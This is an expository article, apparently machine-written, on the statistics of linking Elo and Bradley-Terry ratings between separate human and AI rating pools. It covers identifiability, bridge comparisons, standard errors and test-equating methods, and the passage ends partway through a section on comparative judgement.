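# Linking pairwise preference ratings across human and AI populations

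## Ratings from pairwise comparisons and the pools they belong to

A pairwise rating summarizes how often something wins in one-on-one comparisons with others. Arpad Elo devised the best-known system for chess. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and the international federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. AI evaluators now use nearly the same arithmetic to rank AI models, with votes between rival answers in place of games. Here, a *contestant* is anything that receives a rating, whether a player, a program, an AI model or a person's piece of work. A *rating pool* is a set of contestants whose ratings come from comparisons among themselves.

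Ratings from different pools can be similar without being comparable. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI and Google were rated 1,503, 1,495 and 1,494 on Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbot answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A chess player can also be rated 1,500, which Elo intended to be the median among people keen enough to join the US federation, according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024). The similar ratings don't show whether the chatbots are as good as the chess player at anything, because no chess player has ever been a contestant in an Arena vote and votes on chatbot answers don't count toward chess ratings.

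The problem is easier to miss when both pools do the same task. Suppose one company rates AI models by comparing the contracts they draft, and a bar association rates lawyers by comparing theirs. A model and a lawyer both rated 1,500 may still draft contracts of very different quality, because nobody has compared the models' contracts with the lawyers'. Comparing the ratings requires a *link*, a rule supported by data that converts ratings in one pool to the scale of the other.

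### The Bradley-Terry and Elo formulas

Most of these ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its simplest form each contestant has a positive strength S, and the chance that i beats j is Sᵢ / (Sᵢ + Sⱼ). A contestant three times as strong as its opponent therefore wins 75% of the time. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, points out that strengths in this form grow awkwardly fast. On a ladder of players who each beat the one below 75% of the time, they run 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Taking logarithms turns the ladder into equal steps. With θ for the natural logarithm of S, the model becomes:

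P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The chance now depends only on the difference θᵢ − θⱼ, which is the logarithm of the odds that i wins, or log-odds for short. The Elo scale stretches this one so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

The two formulas agree when one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10 rating points, or about 173.7. To publish Elo-style numbers, an evaluator fits the θ values, multiplies them by 173.7 and adds a constant. Kargi and Salinas (2026) add 1,500 in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* and note that only differences on the scale have meaning.

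A contestant rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the time. Dividing 200 by 400 gives 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is 3.162, so the odds are 3.162 to 1 and the win rate is 3.162/4.162. The same gap is 1.151 units of log-odds. In the March 2026 Arena figures, Anthropic's best model leads OpenAI's by 22 points, so it should win only about 53 of every 100 votes between them. Wise estimates that reliably detecting a 20-point lead takes hundreds of games.

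Chess counts a draw as half a point, so the formula predicts a player's share of the points rather than of the wins. Arena likewise counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

### Updating game by game and fitting all results at once

Elo wanted a method that a tournament official could carry out with a hand calculator. After a game, the player's new rating is the old rating plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. If K is 20, a player rated 1,500 has an expected score of 0.24 against a player rated 1,700 and gains about 15 points by winning. The official doesn't have to look up old games. Recent results count for more than old ones, which suits human players because they improve and decline.

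The drawback is that the order of games affects the ratings. Suppose two players start at 1,500, with K set to 32, and each beats the other once. The first winner rises to 1,516, then loses about 17.5 points as the new favorite and finishes at about 1,498.5. The other player finishes at about 1,501.5, ahead despite having the same record, because they won last. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a larger demonstration, in which replaying the same Arena votes in reverse order substantially changed the models' ratings.

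Elo's update can also overshoot when it is applied once to a large batch of games. Wise gives the example of a program rated 1,250 that wins 65% of its games against an opponent with the same rating, which should put it near 1,357. Applying the update once to a batch of 400 games, with K at 116, gives 8,210. The formula uses the old rating to compute the expected score for the whole batch, so the correction grows with the number of games. Human tournaments are too short for this to cause much error, but AI developers often run hundreds of games at a time.

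The alternative is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to every result at once. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. At the best fit, each contestant's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The order of the results does not affect the ratings. The ratings are unique, up to a constant, only if enough wins and losses connect the contestants.

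Arena switched from the first method to the second in December 2023. It had already been working around the order problem by computing Elo scores from 1,000 random reorderings of its votes. It switched because it had the complete record of votes, which chess officials in Elo's day did not, and because most AI models stay the same after release. A joint fit assumes that contestants don't change, so an updated model has to enter as a new contestant. Arena had previously combined the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version scored 1,201 and the newer one 1,152. Users may really have preferred the older version, but Arena also considered that its visitors might have changed over the summer, and that the older version had never been compared with the models that joined after July.

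Some ratings are still called "Elo" but calculated with a different method. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a Bradley-Terry model to all its votes together and publishes the results as Elo ratings. A reader cannot tell from the label which calculation produced a number.

### How an arena leaderboard collects votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena, which began under that name in 2023, collects votes. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models chosen by the site answer side by side. The visitor votes for one model, "tie" or "both are bad", and may keep chatting first if the choice is hard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

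Arena shows the models' names only after a visitor votes, and according to its *FAQ*, it excludes from the rankings any vote cast by a visitor who knows which model is which. It also filters out conversations in which a model reveals its identity. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Arena pairs closely matched models more often because a vote between them is more informative than one between a strong model and a weak one. It then weights the votes to correct for this imbalance when fitting the ratings.

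An Arena rating measures how well a model's answers please the site's visitors on the questions they bring. Different visitors would make a different pool. SciArena began with 102 researchers, who asked about the scientific literature and voted on long answers with citations. By January 2026, it had 20,832 votes on 47 models. OpenAI's o3 has had a rating on both sites, but there is no reason for the two ratings to match, since they come from different judges and different questions.

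### Reference values and anchors

Because the formulas use only differences between ratings, each pool's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose one pool has three AI models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, rated 1,500, 1,400 and 1,200, and another has two human players, Nora and Omar, rated 1,700 and 1,500. Adding 500 points to every model's rating and none to the players' ratings would leave the differences within each pool unchanged.

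| Pairing | Gap before | Predicted score | Gap after | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder against Birch | 100 | 64% | 100 | 64% |
| Birch against Cedar | 200 | 76% | 200 | 76% |
| Nora against Omar | 200 | 76% | 200 | 76% |
| Alder against Omar | 0 | 50% | 500 | 95% |

Every prediction within a pool stays the same. The bottom row changes from an even match to a near-certain win for the model, although no one has played a game. Neither figure in that row was a prediction, because no data supported the rating gap.

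For the same reason, a rating gap can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model on Arena led the best open-weight model by 49 points in March 2026, or "3.4%" of the lower rating of 1,454. Adding 500 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 2.5% without changing anything else. The 49-point gap is meaningful because it implies that the leader should win about 57% of votes between the two.

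The data don't determine a zero, so someone has to choose one. An evaluator can do this by assigning a number, called a *reference value*, to one contestant. Chiang and colleagues, for example, set the first model's coefficient to 0. A single organization can use more than one zero. In the sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, the top model in a set of votes from 2025 is rated 1,124, at a time when the public leaderboard already had models at around 1,400.

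Leaderboard operators often call a rating scale "anchored" when they have set one model's score to a chosen number. The term can mislead, because the number is arbitrary. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which tests AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations, labels its scale "Anchored to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600". In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866. The 266-point gap predicts that the test's AI judges would prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. If the company had set DeepSeek's score to 1,000, Claude's would be 1,266 and the prediction would still be 82%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that another of the company's tests, AA-Briefcase, is anchored to GPT-5.5 at medium effort, with a score of 1,000. A score of 1,600 on one test therefore has no fixed relation to 1,600 on the other, and neither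 score shows where a human accountant or lawyer would fall.

In the stricter sense that matters for linking, an *anchor* is a contestant or test item that has been rated in both pools, such as a chess player with ratings from FIDE and the website Chess.com. Players with both ratings make it possible to compare the two scales, and the University at Buffalo notes put Chess.com's ratings more than 200 points above FIDE's. Unlike a reference value, which is chosen and so cannot be wrong, an anchor provides information about how two pools relate, and that information can be mistaken.

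### The offset and the unit

A link between two pools has to supply two numbers. The *offset* is the number of points added to every rating in one pool to put it on the other pool's scale. If an anchor is rated 1,500 in a pool of models and 1,900 in a pool of people, and a point means the same in both, the offset from the model pool to the human pool is 400.

The *unit* is the amount of strength that one rating point stands for. It is tempting to think that the Elo scale has already taken care of this, because 400 points always means odds of 10 to 1. But those are the odds under one pool's judges, tasks and rules. Imagine two models 200 points apart, so that careful judges prefer the better one 76% of the time. Replace half of the votes with coin flips, and the better model wins only 63%, which the formula turns into a gap of 92 points. The models have not changed. (A pair that was 400 points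 apart would shrink to 151, not to 184, so even a change of unit repairs the damage only approximately.)

Real judges produce this kind of difference. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI models judge battles from Arena and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The rated models stayed in mostly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but the gaps between their ratings differed. Strong models tended to be rated too high and weak ones too low, and the average error ranged from 27.5 to 63.4 points depending on the judge.

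With both unknowns in play, the conversion is:

rating on the human scale = a × rating on the AI scale + b

Here a corrects the unit and b is the remaining offset. One anchor cannot determine both. Suppose a second anchor has a rating of 1,300 among the models and 1,600 among the people. The two anchors are then 200 points apart among the models and 300 among the people, so a is 1.5 and b is −350. A model rated 1,700 converts to 2,200, whereas the offset of 400 alone would give 2,100. This disagreement grows the further a model lies from the anchors, which is a problem when the models of most interest are the strongest ones.

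Both numbers rest on the assumption that the two pools measure the same kind of strength, which no calculation can establish. The University at Buffalo notes give an example where this assumption fails. The journalist Nate Silver rated the NFL's 32 American football teams by starting them all at 1,500 and running Elo's updates over past seasons. The Buffalo Bills reached 1,704, but that does not make them better than a chess player rated 1,600. No result could disprove an offset chosen to link football and chess ratings. The chatbot at 1,500 is in much the same position. It could earn a chess rating by entering tournaments, but that rating would measure its chess and not its conversation. Ratings of contracts written by models and by lawyers are more promising to link, provided that the judges in both pools want the same things from a contract.

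Evidence for links between pools comes from programs that have played in human rating pools, the shared questions that test designers have long put into different exams, programming contests that give people and models the same problems, and some evaluations of paid work that include *bridge comparisons*, in which a judge chooses directly between a person's work and a model's. The theory of what we can learn from separate pools comes first, because it limits what this evidence can establish.

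## What mathematics allows when two pools share no comparisons

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the ratings that make the observed results most probable, so the results can determine the offset between two pools' ratings only if changing the offset changes the probability of those results. When no member of one pool has been compared with a member of the other, that probability is the same for every offset.

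### Why the offset stays free

Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the Bradley-Terry chance of winning for a contestant who is stronger by x. If i has beaten j w times and lost to j l times, the probability of that record is proportional to

σ(θᵢ − θⱼ)^w × σ(θⱼ − θᵢ)^l

The likelihood of a full set of results is the product of one such factor for every pair that has met. With AI models in one pool, people in the other and no bridge comparisons, each factor involves either two models or two people, so the product splits in two:

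L = L_AI(strengths of the models) × L_human(strengths of the people)

Adding any number c to the strength of every model leaves the differences between models the same, as with the 500 points added earlier, so L_AI does not change. L_human does not contain c, so the likelihood is the same for every c.

Suppose that in the invented pools from before, Alder won 64 of 100 comparisons with Birch, Birch won 76 of 100 with Cedar, and Nora won 76 of 100 games against Omar. These results are equally probable whether Alder is 200 points below Nora or 1,000 points above her. With 100,000 results per pair, we could estimate the gaps inside each pool to within a few points, but the offset between the pools would be just as undetermined as before. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) write in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that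 in this situation "no amount of data will be able to resolve the ranking" between members of different groups.

The same problem arises with benchmark scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) treats an AI agent's score as the sum of a model effect and an effect from the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The entries can be ranked together only if shared models and scaffolds connect them all. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena, warns that even a single leaderboard can become disconnected over time if retiring old models leaves no comparisons linking one set of contestants to the rest.

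### Ford's condition and one-sided results

A single comparison between two pools connects them, but it may not produce a finite offset. The exact requirement is that, however the contestants are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Ernst Zermelo found this requirement in 1929, and the mathematician L. R. Ford published it in 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state it equivalently as there being no division in which one group won every game against the other.

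Suppose Alder wins all ten games against Nora. These bridge games contribute a factor of σ(d)^10 to the likelihood, where d is Alder's lead. That factor is about 0.001 at a lead of zero, 0.39 at 400 points, 0.91 at 800 and 0.99 at 1,200. It keeps rising as the lead grows, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. A program that searches for the maximum will keep raising Alder's rating until it reaches its iteration limit. According to Butler and Whelan, the usual reason such programs hit that limit is that no finite estimate exists.

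One-sided results between the pools also distort fitted probabilities for contestants who never played anyone in the other pool. Butler and Whelan sort pairs of contestants by the chains of wins connecting them. If chains run both ways, the fitted win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, it is exactly 1 for the contestant at the winning end, and if there are none, it is arbitrary. For example, Cedar is 300 points weaker than Alder and has never played Nora, but Cedar beat Birch, Birch beat Alder and Alder beat Nora, so Cedar's fitted probability of beating Nora is 1.

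Ten straight wins do provide a lower bound on Alder's lead. If the true lead were less than about 183 points, a run like that would happen less than 5% of the time. A hundred straight wins would raise the bound to about 607 points, but neither record provides an upper bound.

A single draw makes the estimate finite if the evaluator counts it as half a win and half a loss, but the estimate will still be very imprecise. Some models instead treat a draw as a third outcome with its own parameter. For a broad family of these models, the exact condition for a finite estimate was unknown until Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*.

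Ford's condition can fail even in a single pool with a fair amount of data. In *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2020) simulated 100 contestants with about 21 comparisons each, giving every pair the same chance of meeting. The condition failed in 0.3% of runs when all contestants were equally strong. It failed in 7% when the strongest was ten times as strong as the weakest, which is 400 points on the Elo scale, and in 48% when the spread was 800 points. Failure is more likely still when two pools differ greatly in strength and have only a few comparisons between them.

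### Gaps that come from the software

Ratings software often returns a full set of ratings even when the data cannot support one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation with known true skills, in which a dense set of comparisons closely recovered the right order, while sparse or disconnected sets produced inaccurate estimates. A reader cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a gap between two of them came from results or from a default setting.

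Rating software commonly penalizes large ratings by default. It subtracts a small multiple of the sum of the squared ratings from the log-likelihood, which keeps every estimate finite. Within a pool, ample data outweigh the penalty. But when no comparisons connect two pools, shifting all of one pool's ratings by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the penalty alone determines the offset between the pools. The penalty is smallest when each pool's ratings average zero, which amounts to assuming that the average model is as good as the average person. Making the penalty a thousand times weaker does not remove this assumption, because the data still contain no information about the offset.

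In the example, Alder is 133 points above the average of the three models, and Nora is 100 points above the average of the two people. A small penalty therefore puts Alder 33 points ahead of Nora, which predicts that Alder would win 55% of the time. If the AI company then adds a weak model, Damson, 700 points below Alder, the models' average falls and the software moves the whole pool up to compensate. Alder's lead over Nora grows to 175 points and the prediction rises to 73%, even though Alder has not changed and no model has played a person.

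Starting everyone at 1,500 has the same effect. If all players have the same K, the winner of each game gains as many points as the loser drops, so each pool's average stays at 1,500. Statistical priors also add assumptions. BradleyTerryScalable, a package for the programming language R, can fit unconnected data by placing a gamma prior on each strength S. When this prior is weak, it equalizes the pools' average S rather than their average log S, which gives a different answer.

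| How the offset is set | Alder's lead over Nora | Lead after Damson joins |
|---|---|---|
| Small penalty on squared strengths | 33 | 175 |
| Common starting value, after long play | 33 | 175 |
| Weak gamma prior on S | 22 | 70 |
| Alder and Omar both assigned 1,500 | −200 | −200 |
| Separate fit for each pool | No value | No value |

Only the last row uses no invented information. The documentation for *btfit*, the package's fitting function, gives it as one of two options, along with the prior. Among other packages, PlackettLuce adds made-up rankings that work much like a prior, and scorio returns equal strengths for everyone if the data contain no decisive results. Both are reasonable ways to keep a program running, but equal ratings from scorio in that case are not evidence of equal ability.

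A method's defaults can also decide the order when very few comparisons link two pools. In *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, Yan (2014) gives an example with four objects. Object 1 beat object 2 in two of three comparisons, object 4 beat object 3 in two of three, and the only comparison linking the two pairs is one win for object 1 over object 4. An earlier method adds a small number of fictitious wins in each direction to every pair, including pairs that never met. With 0.1 fictitious wins, object 2 finishes about 102 points ahead of object 4, but with 0.5, object 4 finishes about 5 points ahead of object 2.

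Yan proposed adding fictitious wins only to pairs that have met. Unconnected pools then correctly have no solution, and the order in the example stays the same at every setting from 0.001 to 2. But the size of the gap is still an artifact of the setting. Object 1's lead over object 4, based on one real result, ranges from about 1,200 points at the lowest setting to about 70 at the highest.

### How precise a direct link is

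Suppose one contestant from each pool meets the other n times, and set aside any error in their ratings within the pools. Let d be the gap between them in log-odds and p = σ(d) the chance that the first one wins. The slope of the log-likelihood is the number of wins minus np, and around the peak it falls at a rate of np(1 − p). A faster fall means a sharper peak and a more precise estimate, and for large n the standard error of d is 1/√(np(1 − p)). Converted to Elo points:

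standard error ≈ 173.7 / √(np(1 − p))

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as a match becomes lopsided, because a predictable result provides little information.

| Favorite's win rate | Gap in points | Standard error with 100 comparisons | Comparisons for a standard error of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 35 | 300 |
| 75% | 191 | 40 | 400 |
| 90% | 382 | 58 | 840 |
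| 95% | 512 | 80 | 1,590 |
| 99% | 798 | 175 | 7,600 |

With 100 evenly matched comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the offset still extends roughly 70 points, or about two standard errors, in each direction.

The last row makes 100 comparisons look more reliable than they are. A favorite who wins 99% of the time will win all 100 about 37% of the time, making the estimated rating gap infinite. If the underdog wins once, the estimate is 798 points, and if it wins twice, 676. It takes about 300 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one upset.

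### Chains through other opponents

A link can also run through intermediate contestants. If Alder has played Nora, and Nora has played Omar, the estimated gap between Alder and Omar is the sum of the two estimated gaps, and their error variances also add. Suppose Alder and Nora are evenly matched, Nora is 200 points stronger than Omar, and each pair has played 100 games. The standard errors of the two gaps are 35 and 41 points, so the standard error of the gap between Alder and Omar is √(35² + 41²), or about 54 points.

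The standard error of a rating gap can be calculated as if the comparisons formed an electrical network. Each pair that has met is a wire with resistance 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons between them and p is the probability that one beats the other. Resistances add in series, and their reciprocals, the conductances, add in parallel. The effective resistance R between two contestants is what a meter connected to them would read across the whole network, and the standard error of the gap between them is about 173.7 × √R Elo points. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) identifies this resistance with the Cramér-Rao bound, the limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be. With enough data, maximum likelihood comes close to this bound.

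From this we can work out when an intermediate opponent helps. Suppose two contestants are 800 points apart and the organizer can afford 100 games. The organizer can have the two play each other every time, or split the games equally among the steps of a chain of evenly spaced intermediate opponents.

| Steps | Games per step | Gap per step | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 800 | 175 |
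| 2 | 50 | 400 | 121 |
| 3 | 33 | 267 | 136 |
| 4 | 25 | 200 | 163 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 357 |

Adding one opponent midway between them cuts the error by almost a third. Each game then gives about eight times as much information, because p(1 − p) rises from about 0.01 to 0.083. This outweighs the effect of having half as many games for each step and adding the errors from both steps. Further steps bring smaller gains because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, while the errors keep accumulating.

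When N games are split evenly across k equal steps, the standard error of the estimated gap is 173.7 × k / √(Np(1 − p)), where p is the favorite's win rate in a single step. The error is smallest with steps of about 417 points, a win rate of 92%, whatever the total gap and the number of games. Because the number of opponents must be whole, direct games are best for gaps of up to about 578 points, and one midway opponent is better just beyond that. Two midway opponents with 25 games on each side give the same precision as one with 50 on each side. They also give the organizer two separate estimates of the gap to check against each other.

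More data within each pool cannot make up for having few bridge comparisons between them. Even if every rating within both pools were perfect, the standard error of a gap between the pools would be at least 347/√B points, where B is the number of bridge comparisons. With 100 bridge comparisons, the minimum is about 35 points, and adding Arena's first 240,000 votes between AI models would not lower it.

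### Theorems on weakly connected pools

Much of the theory of large comparison networks assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, notes that this assumption ignores the clustering found in real networks. Two pools with only a few comparisons between them are an extreme case of clustering, so the useful theorems are the ones that allow any pattern of comparisons.

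Ratings linked through a bottleneck can be much more accurate than some early general bounds guaranteed. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) consider n contestants arranged as a barbell, with two fully compared groups at the ends of a long chain. They proved a bound on the relative error that grows as √n, whereas a previous bound grew as n^3.5. They also showed that no method can do much better than the square root of the network's resistance. The remaining growth comes from the length of the chain. For two star-shaped groups joined at their centers, where every route is short, the bound does not grow with n, apart from logarithmic factors.

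The number of comparisons needed depends on where they are made. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, study two fully compared pools of n/2 contestants each, joined by a single pair. If every pair that meets does so equally often, their general bound requires on the order of n⁵ log n comparisons. The requirement drops to the order of n² if the organizer compares each pair inside the pools once and the bridging pair n times, fits the pools separately, and then shifts one pool's ratings by the gap measured at the bridge. For 100 contestants, that is 2,450 comparisons inside the pools and 100 across. The n⁵ figure is probably too high, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose for very sparse or irregular networks. The resistance calculation also implies that comparisons should be concentrated on the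 bridge.

They also simulated overlapping "islands" of contestants, with comparisons only inside each island. Fitting each island separately, then shifting the ratings to agree on the shared contestants, was mostly more accurate than fitting all the data together. Their standard joint fit includes a penalty on large ratings, which pulls the islands' ratings toward a common average and may account for some of the difference.

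A long chain of comparisons can still link distant contestants accurately. Chess players, for example, mostly meet others near their own level. Chen analyzed networks of this kind, in which n contestants are arranged in a line and each meets only its r nearest neighbors on either side. Once r is on the order of √n, the two ends of the line can be compared nearly as accurately as neighbors.

The most general result is from October 2026. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove that, provided the spread of strengths stays bounded, the error in every estimated gap is with high probability at most a constant times

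√(R log n) + (log n)² / λ₂

Here R is the effective resistance between the two contestants, computed from the numbers of comparisons, and λ₂, the spectral gap, measures how well connected the whole network is. The theorem requires λ₂ to grow faster than (log n)². For two pools of m contestants each, with B bridge comparisons between them, λ₂ is at most 2B/m. With 50 contestants in each pool, B would have to be about 530 for that limit to reach (log 100)², which is about 21. The theorem concerns growing networks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the theorem gives no guarantee for large pools linked by a handful of bridge comparisons. Han and colleagues give an alternative bound suited to the opposite case, where a pair has very many direct comparisons.

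The second term in their formula can matter in practice. In their example, two contestants never meet but each plays the same large set of opponents L times. The stronger one has four times the odds of the weaker, a gap of 241 rating points. Maximum likelihood overstates this gap by about 3/(4L) in log-odds. With 1,000 shared opponents and 10 games against each, the estimate is about 13 points too high and its standard error is about 5 points, so a narrow confidence interval would usually miss the true gap. More games against each opponent would reduce the bias, but more opponents would only narrow the interval.

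### Whether the model holds across the bridge

All of these calculations assume that each contestant has one strength and that the same curve converts differences in strength into win rates, both within the pools and between them. Results from within two separate pools cannot test whether this holds between pools, because the Bradley-Terry model could fit every vote between AI models and every game between people and still mispredict contests between an AI model and a person.

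The choice of curve matters most for long chains. Louis Thurstone's older model uses the normal distribution where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic, and Gyarmati and colleagues treat both as members of one family. Suppose each contestant in a chain beats the next one 76% of the time. After four steps, Bradley-Terry predicts that the first contestant will lose to the last about once in 101 games, a gap of 800 points on the Elo scale. Thurstone's model predicts one loss in about 418 games, which would be a gap of nearly 1,050 points. Both models fit the results along the chain equally well, so only direct games between the first and last contestants could show which is more accurate.

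A bridge with a single pair cannot be checked, because some offset between the pools will always reproduce its one win rate. A second pair makes a test possible. If Alder wins 50 of 100 games against Nora, and Nora beats Omar in 76 of 100, Alder should also beat Omar about 76% of the time. Suppose Alder wins only 60 of 100. The shortfall is about twice its standard error, which raises doubt but does not settle the question. If more games confirmed it, the cause might be a different unit in each pool, which takes several anchors to estimate, a cyclic pattern of results that no single scale can represent, or judges who apply different standards when one contestant is a machine. A successful test would cover only Alder, Nora and Omar, at the strengths they had when they played.

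## Methods from educational testing for putting scores on one scale

Exam boards have been linking separate score scales for about a century. They write a new version of an exam for each sitting, partly so that early candidates cannot pass on the questions. The versions are never exactly equally hard, so a student who scores 70% on an easy version may know less than one who scores 60% on a hard one.

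Their methods carry over to pairwise ratings because a test is also a set of contests. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The Rasch model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a test question in place of one opponent. Two exams with no questions or students in common are therefore like two unconnected rating pools.

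### Equating, concordance and prediction

Testing specialists classify links between test scores by how strong a claim each one supports. The strongest kind is equating. As Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, equating aims to make scores interchangeable, so that a converted score can be used for any purpose as if it came from the other test. Exam boards reserve the term for versions of a test built to the same specifications and given in the same way, so the conversion only has to correct unintended differences in difficulty.

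Tests that differ by design can be linked only more loosely. The US National Academies use "calibration" for linking tests that share a framework but differ in specifications, such as a short screening test and its full-length counterpart. A concordance links tests of different things, such as the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission exams with different content. A concordance table pairs the scores that have the same percentile rank in a group of students. It does not show that the exams measure the same abilities, and another group of students might produce a different table.

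Prediction, by contrast, estimates the score a particular student is likely to get on the other test. Suppose two exams both have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and their scores correlate at 0.8. A concordance pairs 700 with 700. But the best prediction for a student with 700 on the first exam is 660 on the second, because a very high score usually includes some luck. Predicting the first score from a 660 on the second gives 628, not 700. An evaluator who used regression to convert AI ratings to a human scale would therefore pull the strongest models' ratings toward the average.

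### The requirements for equating

Moses lists six requirements for equating. A link between a human pool and an AI pool can meet some of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Can a human-AI link meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Perhaps, if the tasks and the judges' criteria are the same |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, aids and scoring match | Rarely in full |
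| Equal and high reliability | Both scores contain little random error | Yes, with enough comparisons |
| Equity | At any given ability, it makes no difference which test a person takes | Unlikely |
| Population invariance | Any subgroup gives the same link | Sometimes, and varied anchors can test it |
| Symmetry | Converting a score there and back returns the original | Yes, by choice of formula |

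Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the people tested. If the observed ratings in a pool have a standard deviation of 200 points and each has a standard error of 35, the reliability is 1 − 35²/200², or about 0.97. With a standard error of 100, it drops to 0.75. An evaluator can raise reliability by collecting more comparisons.

Equity is much harder to achieve. Suppose casual voters rate the AI models while senior lawyers rate human-written contracts. A model that writes smooth but legally careless contracts would do better with the voters than with the lawyers, so its rating would depend heavily on which pool it entered. Converting that rating to the human scale would keep the advantage.

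Even exam boards do not fully meet the requirements. Moses describes them as aspirational and notes that critics have called them vague, impractical or impossible. Still, they show why a link between separate human and AI pools will rarely justify treating the ratings as interchangeable. A more realistic aim is a concordance that is valid for contestants like those used to build it.

### Ways to collect linking data

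The simplest design gives both tests to one group. Each person has two scores, so differences in ability between groups cannot distort the link. But people may tire, or learn from the first test in a way that helps with the second. Designers can measure these effects by having half the group take the tests in the opposite order. In pairwise ratings, the equivalent is a set of contestants who enter both pools. Computer programs suit this design because an unchanged program does not tire or improve with practice.

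Another design uses randomly equivalent groups. An exam board alternates two versions as it hands out papers, so that the groups taking each version have about the same ability. Any difference in average scores then comes from the versions. The ACT uses this design, and the SAT has used it since its redesign in 2016.

An organizer could use the same method to link two rating pools by randomly dividing new contestants between them and then aligning the two groups' average ratings. This would take many contestants, because if their strengths have a standard deviation of 200 points, putting 50 in each pool leaves a standard error of 40 points in the offset, even with perfect ratings. Random assignment cannot link a human pool to an AI pool, since no one can assign a contestant to be a person or a program. It could link two panels of judges, though, if an organizer randomly divided one stack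 of contracts between them.

When the groups differ, test designers add an anchor test. One group takes test X and the anchor, and the other takes test Y and the same anchor. The anchor scores show how far the groups differ in ability, so the designers can separate ability from test difficulty. The SAT first used anchors this way in 1941. For ratings, the anchor could be a set of fixed opponents, or pieces of work that the judges in both pools compare with the contestants' own. The design can include both people and AI systems because neither group has to enter the other's pool.

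An anchor test works only if performance on it has the same relation to the main test in both groups. Chess puzzles can fail this condition. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, gave 10,000 puzzles to programs that also played a tournament. The study's smallest program solved 88.9% of the puzzles, and a network from the chess engine Leela solved 88.6%. With the puzzles as an anchor, the two would look equally strong, but Leela's network finished 267 points ahead in the tournament.

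Without an anchor, test designers sometimes use background information about the students. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026) study this approach in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, using data from a national school-leaving exam. Their background variables are school type, first or repeat attempt, and a score from another test. The method assumes that students with the same background would have the same distribution of scores on a given test, whichever group they belong to. Researchers cannot check this assumption from the data, because each group takes only one of the tests. The paper's simulations show that the link becomes biased if the background scores come from tests of different difficulty.

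Matching lawyers with AI models by bar exam score to align the ratings of their contracts would assume that a model and a lawyer with the same score draft equally good contracts, which is close to what researchers would be using the link to find out.

### Comparative judgement with anchor scripts

Schools and exam researchers also use pairwise comparisons. In 1910 the psychologist Edward Thorndike built a scale of handwriting quality by averaging judges' rankings of children's samples. In the 1920s Thurstone developed his theory for building such scales from pairwise comparisons. In the modern version, called comparative judgement, a judge reads two essays and chooses the better one. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to many judges' choices then gives each essay a rating.

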